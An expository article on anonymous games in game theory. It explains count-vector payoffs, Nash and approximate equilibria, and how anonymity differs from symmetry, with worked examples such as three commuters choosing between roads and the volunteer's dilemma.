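# Anonymous games: modelling players whose identities do not matter

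## What is an anonymous game?

In an anonymous game, all players choose from the same set of strategies, and each player's payoff depends on her own choice and on how many of the others make each choice, but not on who those others are. A driver choosing between two roads is in roughly this position, because she cares how many cars are on each road but not whose they are. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, give congestion, participation and voting games as examples, as well as certain markets and auctions. Economists have used such models since the early 1970s, mainly for large populations. Computer scientists became interested later, partly because an anonymous game can be written down compactly even when it has many players.

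### Players, strategies and Nash equilibrium

A finite game consists of a finite set of players, each with a finite list of strategies and a payoff function. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of the players' choices, and each player prefers higher numbers. A pure strategy is a single definite choice, while a mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which a player draws her choice. The players draw independently of one another. A strategy profile lists one strategy, pure or mixed, for every player. Each player judges a profile by her expected payoff, which is the average of her possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

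The standard solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. Nash (1950) introduced it in a two-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, as a profile that "counters" itself, where one profile counters another if each player's strategy in the first is the best she can do against the others' strategies in the second.

Nash also showed that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. If two strategies are both best replies for a player, so is any mixture of them, so the set of profiles countering a given profile is convex (it contains the whole line between any two of its points). Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so the countering relation also holds in the limit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some profile counters itself, which makes it an equilibrium. The argument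 depends on mixed strategies, since a set of isolated pure choices is not convex.

### The count vector

Suppose n players all choose from the same k strategies. The game is anonymous if each player's payoff depends only on her own strategy and on how many of the other n − 1 players choose each strategy. These counts form a vector (x₁, …, xₖ) of non-negative integers that add up to n − 1. If two of her opponents swap strategies, the vector stays the same, and so does her payoff. With only two strategies, the vector can be replaced by the number of opponents who choose the first.

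Daskalakis and Papadimitriou call the count a partition of the other players, while Liu (2026) calls it a histogram in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*. Some authors include the player herself in the count, which makes no real difference in a finite game because she knows her own choice.

Anonymity restricts what a payoff function may take into account, but not how a player values it, so two players who face the same count vector and make the same choice can receive quite different payoffs. *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2007) gives the example of deciding whether to attend an academic conference. One researcher likes a meeting of 200 best, then a crowd of 1,000, then a workshop of 20, while another ranks the three in the opposite order. Both care only about numbers, so the game is anonymous. Neither ranking rises or falls steadily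 with attendance, and the definition does not require it to. If all players share one payoff function, the game is totally symmetric, which is a much narrower class.

The definition excludes games in which a player's payoff depends on which particular people make each choice. A researcher who cares whether her friends are coming is not playing an anonymous game. Neither are drivers who share a road with a lorry that slows traffic as much as two cars, because it matters to them which vehicles are on the road. A common compromise is to sort players into a few types, such as students and senior colleagues, and let payoffs depend on how many players of each type make each choice. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's algorithms extend to these games.

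### Three commuters

Ana, Ben and Cleo drive to work every morning and choose between two roads. Road A is narrow and takes 10 minutes if one of them uses it, 20 if two do and 30 if all three do. Road B is wide and always takes 25 minutes. Each driver wants to spend as little time as possible on the road, so their payoff is the negative of their travel time. The same travel times apply to all three.

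| Own choice | No other on A | One other on A | Two others on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| Road B | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min |

Suppose Ana and Ben take A and Cleo takes B. Ana and Ben each need 20 minutes and would need 25 if they switched. Cleo needs 25 and would need 30 if she switched, because A would then have three users. Nobody gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. There are three such equilibria, because any of the three drivers could be the one on B. No other combination of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If all three take A, any of them can save five minutes by switching to B. If only one or none takes A, someone on B can save time by switching to A.

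The game also has equilibria in mixed strategies. In one of them, everyone takes A with the same probability p. A commuter who takes A meets 2p other cars on average, so her expected time is 10 × (1 + 2p) minutes. She is willing to randomise only if both roads have the same expected time, so 10 × (1 + 2p) = 25, which gives p = 0.75. We can check this with the count vector. When p = 0.75, the number of others on A is zero with probability 1/16, one with probability 6/16 and two with probability 9/16, so her expected time on A is (1 × 10 + 6 × 20 + 9 × 30)/16 = 25 minutes.

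Everyone now expects a 25-minute journey, the same as on road B, so the three get no benefit from having road A. In the pure equilibria, two of them save five minutes each. There are also equilibria in between, where one commuter always takes A and the other two each toss a fair coin. There are three of these, one for each commuter who could be the one always taking A, so even this very small game has seven equilibria in total.

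The three commuters will not necessarily reach any of these equilibria. A Nash equilibrium assumes that each player correctly predicts what the others will do, which is a lot to ask of people who meet once. In *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020) discuss commuters who choose a bridge or tunnel into the city every day, and give two reasons why the assumption is less demanding there. The minor one is that a player has to predict only the distribution of choices, not who makes which choice. The major one is that daily traffic is regular, so people can learn what to expect. Their model has a continuum of drivers, but both reasons apply to some extent to three. Regularity would help Ana predict the traffic once a pattern has settled, but we could not use it to predict which of the seven patterns that will be.

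Now suppose Cleo dislikes road B so much that driving on it feels ten minutes longer. B then feels like 35 minutes to her, and A never takes more than 30, so she takes A whatever the others do. The equilibrium with Cleo alone on B disappears, leaving two pure equilibria, one with Ana alone on B and one with Ben alone on B. The profile in which everyone takes A with probability 0.75 is no longer an equilibrium either, because Cleo would not be willing to randomise. The game is no longer symmetric, since Cleo's table differs from the other two. But it is still anonymous, because each player cares only about how many of the others take road A, not which ones.

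The example is simpler than the general case because travel time on A rises by the same amount with each extra car, so a commuter needs to know only the average number of other cars. In general, she needs the whole probability distribution of the count vector. Suppose road A took 10 minutes with one or two cars but jammed completely with three. Ana might face two opponents who each toss a coin, or one who always takes A and one who never does. The average number of other cars on A is one in both cases. But if Ana takes A, both opponents join her and jam the road with probability 1/4 in the first case, and this never happens in the second. Liu uses the same pair of profiles to show that an anonymous payoff can depend on individual players' probabilities even though only the counts of opponents' actions affect it. Exchanging two opponents' mixed strategies doesn't change the payoff, because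 the distribution of counts stays the same.

### Approximate equilibrium

Many results about anonymous games concern profiles that are only nearly in equilibrium. An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which no player can raise her expected payoff by more than ε by changing only her own strategy. Authors usually scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 so that ε is comparable across games. In the original commuter game, where all three commuters are alike, this scaling can give the worst journey, 30 minutes, a payoff of 0 and the best, 10 minutes, a payoff of 1, so each minute saved is worth 0.05. When everyone takes road A, each commuter could save five minutes by leaving it, so the profile is a 0.25-equilibrium.

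The stricter, well-supported form requires that every strategy a player uses with positive probability come within ε of her best one. Suppose that, in the equilibrium with Ana and Ben on A and Cleo on B, Cleo switches to A one day in ten. On those days she needs 30 minutes instead of 25, which adds half a minute to her average and lowers her scaled payoff by 0.025. Ana and Ben now expect 21 minutes and still have no reason to move, so the profile is a 0.025-equilibrium. But A takes Cleo five minutes longer than B, so the profile is a well-supported ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 0.25. The ordinary definition is looser because it averages her loss on those days over all days. Liu points out that, in general, a strategy used with probability γ in an ordinary ε-equilibrium can fall short of the player's best by as much as ε/γ.

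The terms are easy to confuse in the literature because Daskalakis (2008), in *An Efficient PTAS for Two-Strategy Anonymous Games*, and the 2008 paper with Papadimitriou both use "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the well-supported notion and "ε-approximate Nash equilibrium" for the ordinary one. Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ordinary one. Liu cites a conversion in the other direction by Chen, Durfee and Orfanou, which turns an ordinary equilibrium with error at most ε²/(16kn) into a well-supported one with error ε. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For 20 players, three strategies and ε = 0.1, the ordinary equilibrium must have an error of at most about 0.00001.

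Neither form guarantees that an exact equilibrium is close by. Suppose each player has two strategies, and one always gives a payoff higher by a small amount δ, whatever the others do. If everyone plays the worse strategy, nobody can gain more than δ by switching, but in the only exact equilibrium everyone plays the better one.

### What anonymity saves

A general game in which n players each choose among k strategies has kⁿ combinations of choices. Specifying the game requires a payoff for each player at each combination, or n × kⁿ numbers. With 20 players and three strategies, that is 20 × 3²⁰, or about 70 billion.

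In an anonymous game, a player's payoff table needs only one entry for each combination of her k strategies and the possible count vectors. We can count the vectors by drawing the n − 1 opponents as dots in a row, with k − 1 dividers separating those who choose different strategies. The row has n + k − 2 positions, and each way of choosing k − 1 of them for the dividers gives one count vector. The number of vectors is therefore C(n + k − 2, k − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For 20 players and three strategies, this is C(21, 2) = 210. Each player therefore needs 3 × 210 = 630 payoff numbers, and the 20 players together need 12,600. If the game is totally symmetric, one table of 630 numbers is enough for all of them.

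| Kind of game | Payoff numbers | 3 players, 2 strategies | 20 players, 3 strategies | 40 players, 3 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | n × kⁿ | 24 | about 7 × 10¹⁰ | about 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Anonymous | n × k × C(n + k − 2, k − 1) | 18 | 12,600 | 98,400 |
| Totally symmetric | k × C(n + k − 2, k − 1) | 6 | 630 | 2,460 |

For two strategies the anonymous formula reduces to 2n², the figure given in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Goldberg and Turchetta, 2014). The saving is small for the commuters, who need 18 numbers instead of 24, but it grows with the number of players. With three strategies, doubling the players from 20 to 40 makes the anonymous table about eight times as long and the general one about seven billion times as long. For a fixed number of strategies k, the length of the anonymous description grows polynomially in the number of players,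 like nᵏ. This length affects computation as well as storage, because an algorithm must at least read its input.

All of this depends on there being few strategies. With enough of them, anonymity is hardly a restriction, as Daskalakis and Papadimitriou explain with a simple trick. They enlarge the strategy set of any game so that each player announces an identity along with her original choice, and they punish anyone who announces an identity other than her own. The counts then determine who did what, so the new game is anonymous even if the old one was not. With 20 players and three original strategies, the new game has 60 strategies, and its payoff table is far longer than the original. So the interesting case, at least for computation, is many players with a small, fixed number of strategies.

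### Where the model came from

The model has roots in economics and the study of traffic. Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's theorem to a continuum of players, each too small to affect the others, and showed that equilibria in pure strategies exist under a restriction on payoffs. The result comes from his 1969 doctoral thesis, and the problem came from a side job advising on transport in Tel Aviv. Also in 1973, Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games, in which players choose among shared facilities whose value depends on the number of users. Andreu Mas-Colell, in *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984), restated Schmeidler's model in terms of distributions, which made it much easier to prove that equilibria exist. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, let each player in a finite congestion game respond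 to crowding in her own way, and Blonski (1999), in *Anonymous games with binary actions*, studied games with two actions. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's papers of 2007 and 2008 then examined how fast one can compute approximate equilibria in games with many players and few strategies.

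## How does anonymity differ from symmetry?

A game is anonymous if players do not tell their opponents apart, and symmetric if every position in it is alike, so that nobody minds which one she occupies. A game can have either property without the other. When Cleo disliked road B, the commuters' game remained anonymous but was no longer symmetric, because her position differed from Ana's and Ben's. Now suppose three people sit in a ring and each can pay 1 to give 2 to the person on her left. This game is symmetric, because everyone is in the same situation, but it is not anonymous, because each person can benefit from only one of the other two and so cares which of them pays. *Symmetric n-player games* (Plan, 2017) calls this game the circular prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by not paying, although all three would gain if all of them paid.

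### Four classes of game

Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2008), in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium*, start from anonymity and add two properties. The first is that all players share one payoff function. The second is that a player doesn't distinguish herself from the others, so her payoff depends only on how many players, including herself, make each choice. Each property can hold or not, which gives four classes of anonymous games. We can tell them apart by what happens to the payoffs when two players exchange choices.

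In an *anonymous* game, if two players exchange actions, nobody else's payoff changes. An example is the commuters' game after Cleo comes to dislike road B. If Ana and Cleo exchange roads, Ben's journey is the same as before, but Ana and Cleo may each get a payoff that neither had before.

In a *symmetric* game, two players who swap actions also swap payoffs. The original commuters' game is symmetric. If Ana takes 20 minutes on road A and Cleo takes 25 minutes on road B, then after they swap roads, Ana takes 25 minutes and Cleo takes 20.

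In a *self-anonymous* game, two players can swap actions without changing anyone's payoff, including their own. Suppose three committee members vote yes or no on a proposal, the majority wins, and each member cares only about the result. If Ana votes yes and Ben votes no, swapping their votes changes nobody's payoff. The members may still disagree about which result is better.

In a *self-symmetric* game, no payoff changes when players swap actions, and all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. The committee is playing such a game if every member values any given result the same.

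Symmetric games and self-anonymous games are both anonymous, and self-symmetric games are the games that are both symmetric and self-anonymous. With three players and two strategies, an anonymous game needs 18 payoff numbers, a self-anonymous game 12, a symmetric game 6 and a self-symmetric game 4. With only two players, every game is anonymous, because each player has just one opponent and so has no opponents to tell apart. Brandt and colleagues suggest that this is one reason anonymity received little attention while game theorists worked mostly on two-player games.

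The distinction between oneself and the others matters less when there are only two strategies. Brandt and colleagues show how to turn any such anonymous game into a self-anonymous one with the same pure equilibria. In the original commuter game, we can replace the payoffs by giving all three drivers 0 if nobody takes A, 15 if one does, 20 if two do and 15 if all three do. A driver who moves from B to A then gains 15 if A was empty, gains 5 if one other driver was on it, and loses 5 if two were. She would save or lose the same number of minutes in the original game, so the outcomes with two drivers on A are still equilibria.

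The conversion can fail with three strategies, as it does for rock-paper-scissors. In a self-symmetric version, both players would get the same payoff, which would depend only on the pair of objects shown. Paper is a better reply to rock than scissors is, so rock and paper would need a higher payoff than rock and scissors. Rock is a better reply to scissors than paper is, so rock and scissors would need a higher payoff than paper and scissors. But scissors is a better reply to paper than rock is, so paper and scissors would need a higher payoff than rock and paper, which contradicts the first two requirements.

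### Counts and permutations

These definitions all use counts. Many authors instead define anonymity through permutations, requiring that a player's payoff stay the same however we rearrange her opponents' choices among them. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games*, observed that both definitions were in wide use but found no complete proof that the two are equivalent, so they wrote one.

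Two lists of opponents' choices have the same counts exactly when one is a rearrangement of the other. Rearranging a list leaves its counts unchanged. Conversely, if two lists have the same counts, we can cross out matching choices one pair at a time. The counts stay equal after each step, so any choice left in one list has a match in the other, and we can continue until both lists are empty. This pairing shows that each list is a rearrangement of the other. A payoff that is the same for all rearrangements is therefore a function of the counts. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2019), in *Structural Relations of Symmetry among Players in Strategic Games*, had already proved the central step, the equivalence between equal counts and rearrangement.

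Recording only how many players chose each action keeps the payoff table short but loses the information about who chose what. Describing a game by permutations of its players preserves that information, so it works better for games where positions are alike but opponents are not interchangeable.

### Price competition around a circle

Plan's main example is a simplified version of Steven Salop's 1979 model of a circular city. Firms are located around a circle, and each sets a price between 0 and 1. Production is free, and a firm's demand is 1 minus its own price plus the average price of its two neighbours. The firm's payoff is its price times its demand.

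Suppose four firms charge 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, in order around the circle. Both neighbours of firm 1 charge 0.2, so firm 1 sells 0.7 units and earns 0.35. If firms 2 and 3 swap prices, firm 1's neighbours charge 0.8 and 0.2, so it sells 1 unit and earns 0.5. The game is not anonymous, because firm 1's profit changes even though the same number of opponents charge each price. If demand depended instead on the average price of all the other firms, firm 1 would earn 0.45 either way. The two models are the same with three firms, since each firm then neighbours both of the others.

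Still, no firm on the circle has a better location than any other. If all the firms' prices move one place round, their profits do too. A permutation of the players is a symmetry of the game if payoffs move with strategies in this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern called a game totally symmetric if every permutation of the players is a symmetry. Plan calls a game weakly symmetric if, for any two players, some symmetry moves the first to the second's position. The four-firm circle is weakly symmetric because rotations can take any firm to any location. It is not totally symmetric, because swapping only firms 1 and 2 changes who is next to whom.

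Weak symmetry can also occur without a circle, as in a knockout tournament with four equally able players. Nobody has an easier draw, but each player cares whether it is her own opponent or someone in the other semi-final who tries hard.

Weakly symmetric games are also fair in the sense that if one player receives a certain payoff in some equilibrium, any other player receives that payoff in some equilibrium too. This holds because a symmetry of the game turns equilibria into equilibria. Plan shows that most of the useful properties of totally symmetric games, including a symmetric equilibrium in mixed strategies when the game is finite, need only weak symmetry. However, fixing the strategies of all but two players in a totally symmetric game leaves a symmetric two-player game, and this can fail under weak symmetry. On the circle, suppose the prices of firms 3 and 4 are fixed and firm 4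 charges more. Firm 1 then has a better position than firm 2, because firm 1 is next to firm 4 and firm 2 is next to firm 3.

Player 1 can have any payoff function in a weakly symmetric game, since we can give every other player the same function with the positions rotated. Total symmetry restricts player 1's payoff function because it requires anonymity. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (*Theoretical Economics*, 2023) stresses how restrictive this is, since anonymity excludes rewards and punishments aimed at a particular player. Economists who assume total symmetry when they need only weak symmetry may therefore exclude many games unnecessarily.

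### Total symmetry is weak symmetry plus anonymity

Total symmetry implies both weak symmetry and anonymity. Plan proves the converse, that the two together imply total symmetry, and the argument is short enough to follow with four players.

Suppose a four-player game is anonymous and every rotation is a symmetry. Then exchanging the strategies of players 1 and 2 is also a symmetry. The exchange and a rotation by one place both give player 1's old strategy to player 2, and both leave her facing the same three strategies, although different opponents play them. After the rotation, player 2 gets player 1's old payoff, because the rotation is a symmetry. By anonymity, her payoff does not depend on which opponent plays which strategy, so she gets the same payoff after the exchange. The same argument works for player 1, using the opposite rotation. Players 3 and 4 keep their own strategies and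 face the same three strategies as before the exchange, so by anonymity their payoffs do not change.

The same argument works for any number of players and does not require the symmetries to be rotations. For any permutation and any player, weak symmetry guarantees a symmetry that takes the player to the same position as the permutation does, and anonymity makes the arrangement of the other players irrelevant. Ham (2018) proves the same theorem in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*. Plan had found a mistake in Ham's earlier proof.

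The theorem is harder to recognise in Ham's paper because he uses different names. Each row of the table matches the terms for one kind of game.

| What the game requires | Brandt and colleagues | Ham | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice and counts of others' choices determine each payoff | anonymous | weakly anonymous | anonymous |
| The same, with one payoff function for all | symmetric | fully symmetric | totally symmetric |
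| Total counts determine each payoff | self-anonymous | anonymous | no separate name |
| Total counts determine one payoff common to all | self-symmetric | fully anonymous | no separate name |
| Every position is alike | no separate name | standard symmetric | weakly symmetric |

The word "anonymous" is the most likely to mislead, because authors define it differently. The original commuters' game is anonymous under the definitions used by Brandt and colleagues and by Plan, but not under Ham's, because a driver's journey depends on which road she takes as well as on the total number of cars on A.

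### A slip in a standard definition

In 1986 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published a definition of a symmetric game that many later authors copied. It is slightly wrong, and the error has a surprisingly large effect. Write u₁ for player 1's payoff function, u₂ for player 2's, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the strategies of three players. Now let player 1 take over player 2's strategy, player 2 take over player 3's and player 3 take over player 1's. Player 1 is then where player 2 was, so symmetry should require

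u₂(s₁, s₂, s₃) = u₁(s₂, s₃, s₁).

Dasgupta and Maskin's definition instead requires

u₁(s₁, s₂, s₃) = u₂(s₂, s₃, s₁).

On the left, player 1 is playing s₁, but on the right player 2 is playing s₃, so their payoffs need not be equal. In the original commuter example, if Ana starts on B and the other two on A, Ana's journey takes 25 minutes. After the rearrangement, Ana and Ben are on A and Cleo is on B. The definition would require Ben's journey to take 25 minutes as well, but it takes 20. So the game would not count as symmetric, even though all three drivers are in exactly the same position.

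With two players, the error makes no difference, because the only rearrangement is a swap, and a swap is its own reverse. With three or more players, the faulty condition implies that all players receive equal payoffs in every outcome. Tohmé and Viglizzo prove this in three steps. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo choose x, y and z.

1. Swap Ana's and Cleo's choices. The condition makes Ana's payoff at (x, y, z) equal to Cleo's at (z, y, x).
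2. Swap Ana's and Ben's choices. Cleo is not involved, so her payoff at (z, y, x) equals her payoff at (y, z, x).
3. Rotate the choices back to (x, y, z). The faulty condition now makes Cleo's payoff at (y, z, x) equal to Ben's at (x, y, z). A correct condition would have made it equal to Ana's, since she is the one who now plays x.

Ana and Ben therefore have the same payoff at (x, y, z), and the same is true of any two players. Tohmé and Viglizzo also show that the faulty definition picks out exactly the self-symmetric games, so it excludes the three-player version of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Plan points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern had warned against this mistake in a footnote, and that Dasgupta and Maskin's companion paper makes clear they did not mean to require equal payoffs.

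### Types and traits

Sorting players into types, such as cars and lorries, gives games that lie between full anonymity and a game in which every identity matters.

The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes role-symmetric games, in which players with the same role share a strategy set and a payoff function, and payoffs depend on how many players in each role choose each strategy. If there is only one role, the game is totally symmetric. If every player has her own role, the definition allows any game. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou use types more loosely. In their extension, a type determines only how a player appears to others, so two players of the same type can have different payoff functions.

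Tables get longer as the number of types grows. With three strategies and ten players of each of two types, there are 55 count vectors for the nine others of a player's own type and 66 for the ten of the other type. The table therefore has 3,630 combinations, compared with 210 if all 20 players are of one type. This is still far below the 1.2 billion combinations of choices that 19 distinguishable opponents could make. But the number of types multiplies the exponent in the running time of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's algorithms, so an algorithm that took time proportional to n⁵ would take time proportional to n¹⁰ with two types.

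The same idea exists for a continuum of players. In *Large Distributional Games with Traits*, Khan, Rath and colleagues give every player a social or biological trait and let payoffs depend on the joint distribution of traits and actions. A player can thus respond to how many people of a certain age or income choose an action, not only to how many people choose it overall. When everybody has the same trait, the model reduces to the ordinary anonymous one.

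In all of these models, the modeller decides who belongs to which type. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, derive types from the game itself. They study games with several rounds in which agents observe only part of what happens. Two agents have the same "structural type" if some symmetry of the game maps one to the other. Agents can differ in structural type even if they always receive the same reward. Firms on a circle would all have the same structural type, although each firm cares which of the others are its neighbours. Structural types therefore generalise weak symmetry, not anonymity.

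### Detecting symmetries

The symmetries so far rearrange the players but not the names of their strategies. Some fair games count as symmetric only if we can change those names too. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Neither player has an advantage, but the game is not symmetric under any of the definitions above, because exchanging the players swaps who wins when the coins match. If we also turn over one player's coin, the payoffs stay the same. Nash's 1951 definition of a symmetry allows us to rename strategies in this way.

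Relabelling actions, without relabelling players, can also preserve payoffs. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pick a colour. They get 12 points each if both pick yellow, both pick blue or both pick green, 10 if both pick red, and nothing if their colours differ. Permuting yellow, blue and green does not change the payoffs, so the players have no way to single out one of the three. If they choose among them at random, they expect only 4 points each. Red is the only colour with no equivalent, so players who must treat equivalent colours alike do best by choosing it, even though a match on red gives fewer points than a match on any other colour.

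How hard it is to find such symmetries depends on whether strategies can be relabelled. If strategy names are fixed, Tewolde and colleagues can test for total symmetry by checking each swap of two players, since combining swaps produces every permutation. They can also compute, in time polynomial in the size of the full payoff table, all the symmetries that only permute players.

When strategies can be relabelled, finding a game's symmetries becomes as hard as well-known problems about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Tewolde and colleagues turn any graph into a game in which two players each name a point, and the payoffs depend on whether the two points are the same, joined or not joined. A relabelling of the strategies preserves the payoffs only if it maps the graph onto itself. Deciding whether a game has any symmetry, other than leaving everything in place,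 is therefore as hard as deciding whether a graph has one. Deciding whether some symmetry moves a player to another's position is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical except for the names of their points. Tewolde and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for either graph problem, although László Babai's algorithm for comparing graphs comes fairly close.

The difficulty comes from large numbers of strategies and arises even with two players. If each player has between two and some fixed number of strategies, the symmetries can again be found in polynomial time, even when strategies can be relabelled. But the running time is polynomial in the size of the full table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. For a game already known to be anonymous, with fixed strategy names, it is much quicker to compare the players' count tables, which are much shorter.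 The game is totally symmetric if these tables are all the same. Otherwise it is not even weakly symmetric, because every weakly symmetric anonymous game is also totally symmetric.

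## Do identical players have to play the same strategy in equilibrium?

Identical players do not have to play the same strategy in equilibrium. In six of the seven equilibria of the original commuter game, the three drivers do not all use the same strategy. In the seventh, they all take road A with probability 0.75. This is a symmetric equilibrium, meaning that all players use the same strategy, pure or mixed. Every finite symmetric game has at least one symmetric equilibrium, which follows from a general theorem about symmetries that Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

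### Nash's theorem

The shortest proof that an equilibrium exists in which everyone plays the same strategy uses only one player's best replies. Suppose everyone except Ana uses the same mixed strategy σ, and let B(σ) be the set of her best replies. We want a strategy σ* that is a best reply to itself, meaning that σ* belongs to B(σ*). Kakutani's theorem applies to B just as it did in Nash's 1950 existence proof, so such a σ* exists. If everyone plays σ*, Ana cannot gain by changing her strategy, and neither can anyone else, because the players are identical.

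For the commuters, σ is the probability p of taking road A. If the other two use a p below 0.75, A is faster on average and Ana should always take it. If they use a p above 0.75, she should never take it, so p is one of her best replies to p only when it equals 0.75.

The argument also makes symmetric equilibria easier to look for. With 20 players and three strategies, a general mixed profile has 40 unknown probabilities, but a symmetric one has only two.

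Nash proved his 1951 theorem differently. He defined a rule that adjusts any profile by giving more weight to the pure strategies that would do better than a player's current mixture. If strategy a has weight c and would raise her payoff by g, its new weight is (c + g)/(1 + G), where G is the sum of the gains from all such strategies. Suppose all three commuters take A with probability 0.5. A then takes 20 minutes on average and B takes 25, so always taking A would save each of them 2.5 minutes, worth 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1. The rule raises the probability of A to 0.625/1.125, or about 0.56, for all three. It treats identical players alike, so it turns symmetric profiles into symmetric profiles. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one symmetric profile unchanged, and any profile it leaves unchanged is an equilibrium.

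This proof works for any finite game and gives an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries. When Cleo dislikes road B, for example, only Ana and Ben are still in identical positions, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which those two play the same strategy. In that equilibrium, Cleo always takes A, and Ana and Ben each toss a fair coin, which gives them an expected 25 minutes on either road. Plan points out that Nash never explicitly stated the special case for symmetric games. Dasgupta and Maskin proved it independently in 1986, remarking that it was well known but that they could not find a reference.

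Weak symmetry is enough for the result, because the one-player proof requires only that all players have the same best replies when everyone else plays σ. On a circle, players in different positions have different neighbours, but this makes no difference if all the others use the same strategy. Plan shows that the condition can hold even without weak symmetry, for instance in a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours but the pattern of links looks different from different players' positions.

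Anonymity alone does not guarantee a symmetric equilibrium, because players may want different things. Brandt and colleagues give a three-player anonymous game whose only equilibrium is asymmetric. Each player chooses left or right and receives a payoff of 0 or 1.

| Player and choice | No other on the right | One other on the right | Two others on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
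| Player 1, right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2, left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 3, left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3, right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 always does better on the left. Player 3 therefore never faces two opponents on the right, so she goes left too. With both of them on the left, player 1 does best on the right. The preference is strict at each step, so this is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

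### The volunteer's dilemma

A symmetric equilibrium always exists in a finite symmetric game, but it can be a bad one. In the volunteer's dilemma, each of n people decides whether to help, for example by reporting a power cut that affects them all. If at least one person helps, everybody gets a benefit of 1, but each helper gives up 0.5.

In each pure equilibrium, exactly one person helps. She gets 0.5 and would get 0 if she stopped, while the others get 1 and would get less if they helped. There are n such equilibria, one for each possible helper.

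In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone stays passive with the same probability q. A player who helps gets 0.5 for certain. If she stays passive, she gets 1 unless all n − 1 others are also passive, so her expected payoff is 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. She is willing to randomise only if the two payoffs are equal, which requires qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.5. The probability that nobody helps is therefore qⁿ, or q/2.

| Players | Chance that each helps | Chance that nobody helps | Average number of helpers |
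|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 0.74 |

More potential helpers make help less likely. However large the group, each person must believe there is a 50% chance that nobody else will help, or she would not be indifferent between helping and doing nothing. As the group grows, her own chance of helping falls towards zero, so the chance that nobody helps rises towards 50%.

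Everyone's expected payoff in the symmetric equilibrium is 0.5. The single helper in a pure equilibrium also gets 0.5, and everyone else gets 1. With ten players, the total is 5 in the symmetric equilibrium and 9.5 in any of the pure ones. So nobody would lose by moving to a pure equilibrium, but each person would prefer somebody else to be the helper.

### Which equilibrium should we expect?

The volunteer's dilemma has many other equilibria, in which some players never help and the rest randomise over whether to help. The players who might help can be any non-empty group, so a game with ten players has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 equilibria, only one of which is symmetric.

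In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended Nash's idea and argued for choosing equilibria that respect a game's symmetries. Suppose ten strangers face the dilemma once and cannot talk. A theory in which player 4 should help and the others should do nothing relies on the number 4, which has no meaning in the game. If the players know only the rules and payoffs, each must reason the same way and reach the same strategy. The players who had to pick a matching colour were in a similar position, since nothing distinguished yellow, blue and green. Plan quotes the economist David Kreps, who wrote that players "might find asymmetric equilibria somewhat unintuitive".

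Plan also shows that the argument picks out symmetric equilibria in exactly the weakly symmetric games, where every position is alike. In these games, any profile that respects all the symmetries gives every player the same strategy. In other games, some profiles respect all the symmetries but give different strategies to different players.

One reply is that real players usually know more than the rules and payoffs, so their situation can be asymmetric even when their payoffs are symmetric. If one of the ten lives next to the substation, or reported the last power cut, everyone may expect her to report this one. Such a convention can be arbitrary, as long as it tells people apart in a way that everyone recognises.

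Repeated play can also create differences between players who start out identical. Suppose two people face the dilemma every day and each tosses a coin to decide whether to help. Each day they toss, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them helps. After the first day this happens, they can take turns, because their history now distinguishes them. Both can follow the same plan from the start ("toss a coin until only one of us has helped, then alternate") and still end up behaving differently. In a 1990 paper on repeated coordination games, Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied how players can learn to coordinate in this way.

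Another objection is that the symmetric equilibrium may be unstable. With two players, suppose Ana helps with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. Ben's best reply is then never to help, and Ana's best reply to that is always to help, so a small error leads them to a pure equilibrium. But this assumes that Ana and Ben adjust separately. If pairs are drawn at random from a large population and more than half of the population helps, everyone does better by not helping, so the share of helpers falls back towards a half. *Symmetric Stability in Symmetric Games* (Hefti, 2016) introduced symmetric stability, which is useful for studying how a symmetric equilibrium responds to shocks that affect all players alike.

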